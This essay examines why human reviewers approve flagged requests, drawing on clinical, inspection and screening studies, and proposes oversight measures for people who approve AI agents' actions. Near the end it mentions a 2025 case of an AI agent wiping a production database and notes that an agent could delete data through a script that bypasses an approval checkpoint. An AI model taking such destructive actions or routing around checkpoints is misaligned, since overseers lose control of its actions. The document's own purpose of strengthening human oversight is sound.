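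Hedt and Gersema's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* describes a trial that tested this on antibiotic prescribing, with 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Patients with colds, flu or acute bronchitis often receive antibiotics that won't help them. All the clinicians were first taught the prescribing guidelines, so ignorance of them is less likely to explain what they prescribed afterwards.

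The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three measures for 18 months. One required clinicians to type a justification for the antibiotic into the patient's record. Another sent them regular emails comparing their prescribing with that of the "top performers" among their colleagues. The third suggested other treatments on the screen. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits where the diagnosis didn't warrant them.

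| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Prescribing fell by a total of 16 to 18 points under the two successful measures, which Hedt and Gersema mistakenly report as the reduction relative to the control group. It also fell by 11 points in the control practices, perhaps because of the education or because the clinicians knew that researchers were watching. Written justification itself probably reduced prescribing by 3 to 9 points. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the three measures had a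 significant effect.

The trial is still some of the best evidence that reviewers can refuse more often without learning to detect anything new. A doctor who has diagnosed a cold and read the guidelines has most of the information they need, and the difficulty is often in refusing a patient who expects a prescription. However, the trial measured prescriptions, not beliefs, so some clinicians may have thought a particular patient was an exception. Others could have recorded a different diagnosis to avoid writing an awkward justification.

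The benefit faded once the prompts stopped. Over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had written justifications, while it fell by about two points in the control practices. Among clinicians who had received the comparison emails, it rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) suggests that the email group had come to see careful prescribing as part of their professional self-image. An organisation that wants written reasons to keep working should expect to keep asking for them.

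Many organisations make staff explain a refusal but let them approve a request with one click, which makes refusing more work than approving. It would be better to require a sentence of explanation from anyone who approves a request with a warning sign. In the example, spending a minute on each of the 5,075 flagged requests would take about 85 hours. Recorded reasons can be perfunctory or false. Doctors pick "will monitor" from a menu, and some CVS pharmacists allegedly recorded calls they had never made, so somebody should read a sample of the reasons and check whether they are true.

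A planned trial could show how much requiring a written reason adds to a warning. According to its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, researchers will divide 181 primary care practices into three groups. The first will continue as usual, doctors in the second will see a flag on patients at elevated risk of an overdose, and doctors in the third will see the flag and also have to make an active choice and justify it. Because doctors in the last two groups will both see the flag, any difference between those groups should come mostly from how doctors respond to it.

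### A second reviewer

Two reviewers may not stop more bad requests than one, because each may make less effort when the other is there, like the doctor and pharmacist who rely on each other. Psychologists call this social loafing.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with images that imitated breast scans. Participants searched 320 images for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In the first experiment, the members of a pair could not see each other's marks, and they worked as hard as people who searched alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Pairs also raised more false alarms, though only about three in 320 images.

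In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had actually scripted the marks, which covered every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. When the marks stopped, second inspectors found about three of the nine remaining targets, roughly as many as people working alone. They relaxed compared with first inspectors, but there was no clear sign that they did worse than they would have alone.

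Second reviewers relax more in some other settings. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which people who checked chemicals while doing other tasks cut their effort substantially once they could see a reliable partner's results. In another, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague had checked it spent less time and missed more errors. A busy manager is in a similar position when a request arrives with a trusted employee's approval. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has made their own is a simple precaution.

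These experiments measure how well people find things, and a second reviewer may help less when the difficulty is refusing than when it is finding. Reviewer B, who suspected 80% of bad requests but refused only a quarter of those, stopped 20%. Two such reviewers working independently, either of whom could stop a request, would stop 36%, but they are unlikely to be independent if they share a manager who dislikes delays. If the second deferred to the first and stopped only 10% of the bad requests that reached them, the pair would stop 28%. If Reviewer B worked alone but refused half of the bad requests they suspected, they would stop 40%. An organisation may therefore gain more by making refusal easier for one reviewer than by hiring a second.

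Hospitals have long used second checks for risky drugs, with modest results. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At that rate, about 1,160 double-checks prevent one error. If each check takes the second nurse two minutes, that is nearly 39 hours of nursing time, which is well spent if the error would be fatal but not if it would only make a tablet slightly late. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether nurses checked independently.

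Hospital staff often leave double-checks incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, the typical participant carried out one of the seven parts of a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons. Two signatures on a form can therefore lead an organisation to trust the checks more than it should.

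### Planted test cases

To check whether X-ray screeners are paying attention, airports use software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and then tells the screener it was a test. Many countries require this, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At many airports, screeners who miss too many of the images have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

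Planted targets can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had participants look for two rare letters, T and O, and added trials that contained one of them. In one experiment, they planted one letter four times as often as the other. Participants' success at finding that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the change for the other was small enough to be chance. In another experiment, participants became no better at finding a letter that was never planted. A bank that tests its tellers only with simulated investment scams may therefore do little to help them recognise a scammer posing as a sheriff.

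The tests also have to look real. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the planted items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes will score well without necessarily getting better at finding weapons.

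This evidence is mostly about noticing bad requests. Planted tests could also make reviewers more willing to refuse, because the next doubtful request might be a test. Suppose the employer in the example adds fake bad requests that show the warning sign, and missing one costs the reviewer $200, the same as missing a real one. Adding 420 tests to the 5,075 real flagged requests would give each flagged request a 9.1% chance of being either bad or a test, just enough to make the reviewer stop it even without the $2 hold. But the reviewer would also stop all 4,995 good requests at $20 each, which would make the job much more unpleasant. Combining a few tests with the $2 hold would achieve the same result with less resentment.

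An organisation could test whether reviewers are reluctant to refuse by planting pairs of requests with identical warning signs. An actor would make one request in person and wait impatiently at the counter, while the other would arrive in writing. If reviewers stop many more of the written requests, training them to spot the signs won't remove the difference.

### False alarms and conflicts of interest

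In the example, 98% of the requests the reviewer holds are good. A manager who judged holds by their results would conclude that the reviewer was nearly always wrong. Similarly, the audit supervisors studied by Brazel and colleagues gave lower ratings to justified investigations that found nothing. If the manager then raised this at every appraisal, the hold would soon cost the reviewer more than $2.

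An employer can leave holds out of its measures of speed and customer satisfaction, so that reviewers aren't penalised for placing them. It can then have an assessor check a sample of holds to see whether the warning sign was really there, without telling the assessor how the request turned out. The main drawback is that the rule also protects reviewers who place holds carelessly, so the sample has to be large enough to catch them. The best evidence for this measure is the finding that auditors became more sceptical when supervisors consistently rewarded justified investigations.

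Protection helps less when reviewers want the request to succeed. A pharmacist whose bonus depends on sales loses money by refusing, even if nobody complains. The remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't gain from approval, but none of the trials described here tested this. The new reviewer will usually know less about the request and may refuse too often, since delays don't hurt them. A compliance officer who is blamed only for approving bad requests will refuse on almost any suspicion, so their employer should also hold them responsible for needless delays.

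### Proposals for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues recommend versions of many of these measures for people who supervise AI agents, but their position paper doesn't test them. Evidence from other kinds of review supports some of the measures, but it may not apply to someone approving an agent's commands.

| Proposal | Cause it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Require explicit verification before a consequential action | Approving by habit | The drug trial tested something similar, with serious side effects |
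| Ask what assumption an approval rests on | Approving without a good reason | Untested here; the antibiotic trial tested written reasons |
| Add a second human check for consequential actions | One person's mistakes or reluctance | Mixed results from inspection experiments and hospitals |
| Plant known errors in the agent's work | Lapses of attention | Helped people find targets like the planted ones |
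| Keep the reviewer separate from anyone who benefits from approval | Conflict of interest | Untested |
| Remove output targets that discourage scrutiny | Penalties for delay | Untested for agents; some support from audit experiments |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | Approving by habit | Untested; a new proposal from Mitchell and colleagues |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows this may start asking the agent pointless questions to look attentive.

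### An agent that asks to delete production data

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an AI agent wiped a production database. Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to delete a table of old customer records from a production database, and the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that something still uses the table. They would spend two hours finding another way to finish the task if they refused, and 20 hours on repairs if the deletion went wrong. Their threshold for refusing is therefore 2/22, or 9.1%, so they approve, even though a bad deletion might lose the company thousands of hours.

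A hold could change this if it let the developer carry on with other work. If it took only 12 minutes of their time, their threshold would fall to 1.0%, and they would use it. The company would need to settle three things.

The developer can cancel the deletion, but only the person responsible for the data can approve it. That person gains nothing from finishing the developer's task but also knows less about it, so the developer should add a sentence explaining why the records must be deleted.

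The hold hides the table from the service without erasing it, and the agent continues with everything that doesn't depend on permanent deletion. If something breaks, staff can restore the table in minutes. The reviewer sees how many records the table contains, which programs have used it recently, and whether staff have successfully restored a backup of it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, explain that approval checkpoints can sit in the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The company should also remove the agent's permission to erase production data. Otherwise, the agent could delete the table through a script that the checkpoint doesn't recognise.

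The hold expires after 24 hours without a decision. The request then lapses, the table becomes visible again, and the agent has to ask again. A bank's hold usually ends with the bank paying, because the customer has a right to the money. An agent has no such right, so silence should count as a refusal. But the Philadelphia trial is a warning against holds that nobody can override. The company may have to erase someone's data by a legal deadline, or a full disk may be about to stop the service. A second person on call should be able to release the hold at once and record the reason.

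If agents request 50 permanent deletions of production data a month and one of them is bad, holding every request delays 49 good deletions by up to a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews take a little over eight hours a month. Hiding each table before deleting it makes most of those delays nearly harmless, so a company can reasonably hold every such deletion. Holding every file edit as well would again produce so many prompts that people stop reading them.

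### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to ensure effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

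These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the rules might not protect the developer in the example, because an ordinary coding agent may not count as high-risk.

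The list mostly concerns what a reviewer can know and do, which corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues describe as epistemic access and causal power. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could give an employee a working stop button and good training, and still judge them on how many of the system's recommendations they process per hour. The employee could refuse, but their refusal threshold would be as high as before.
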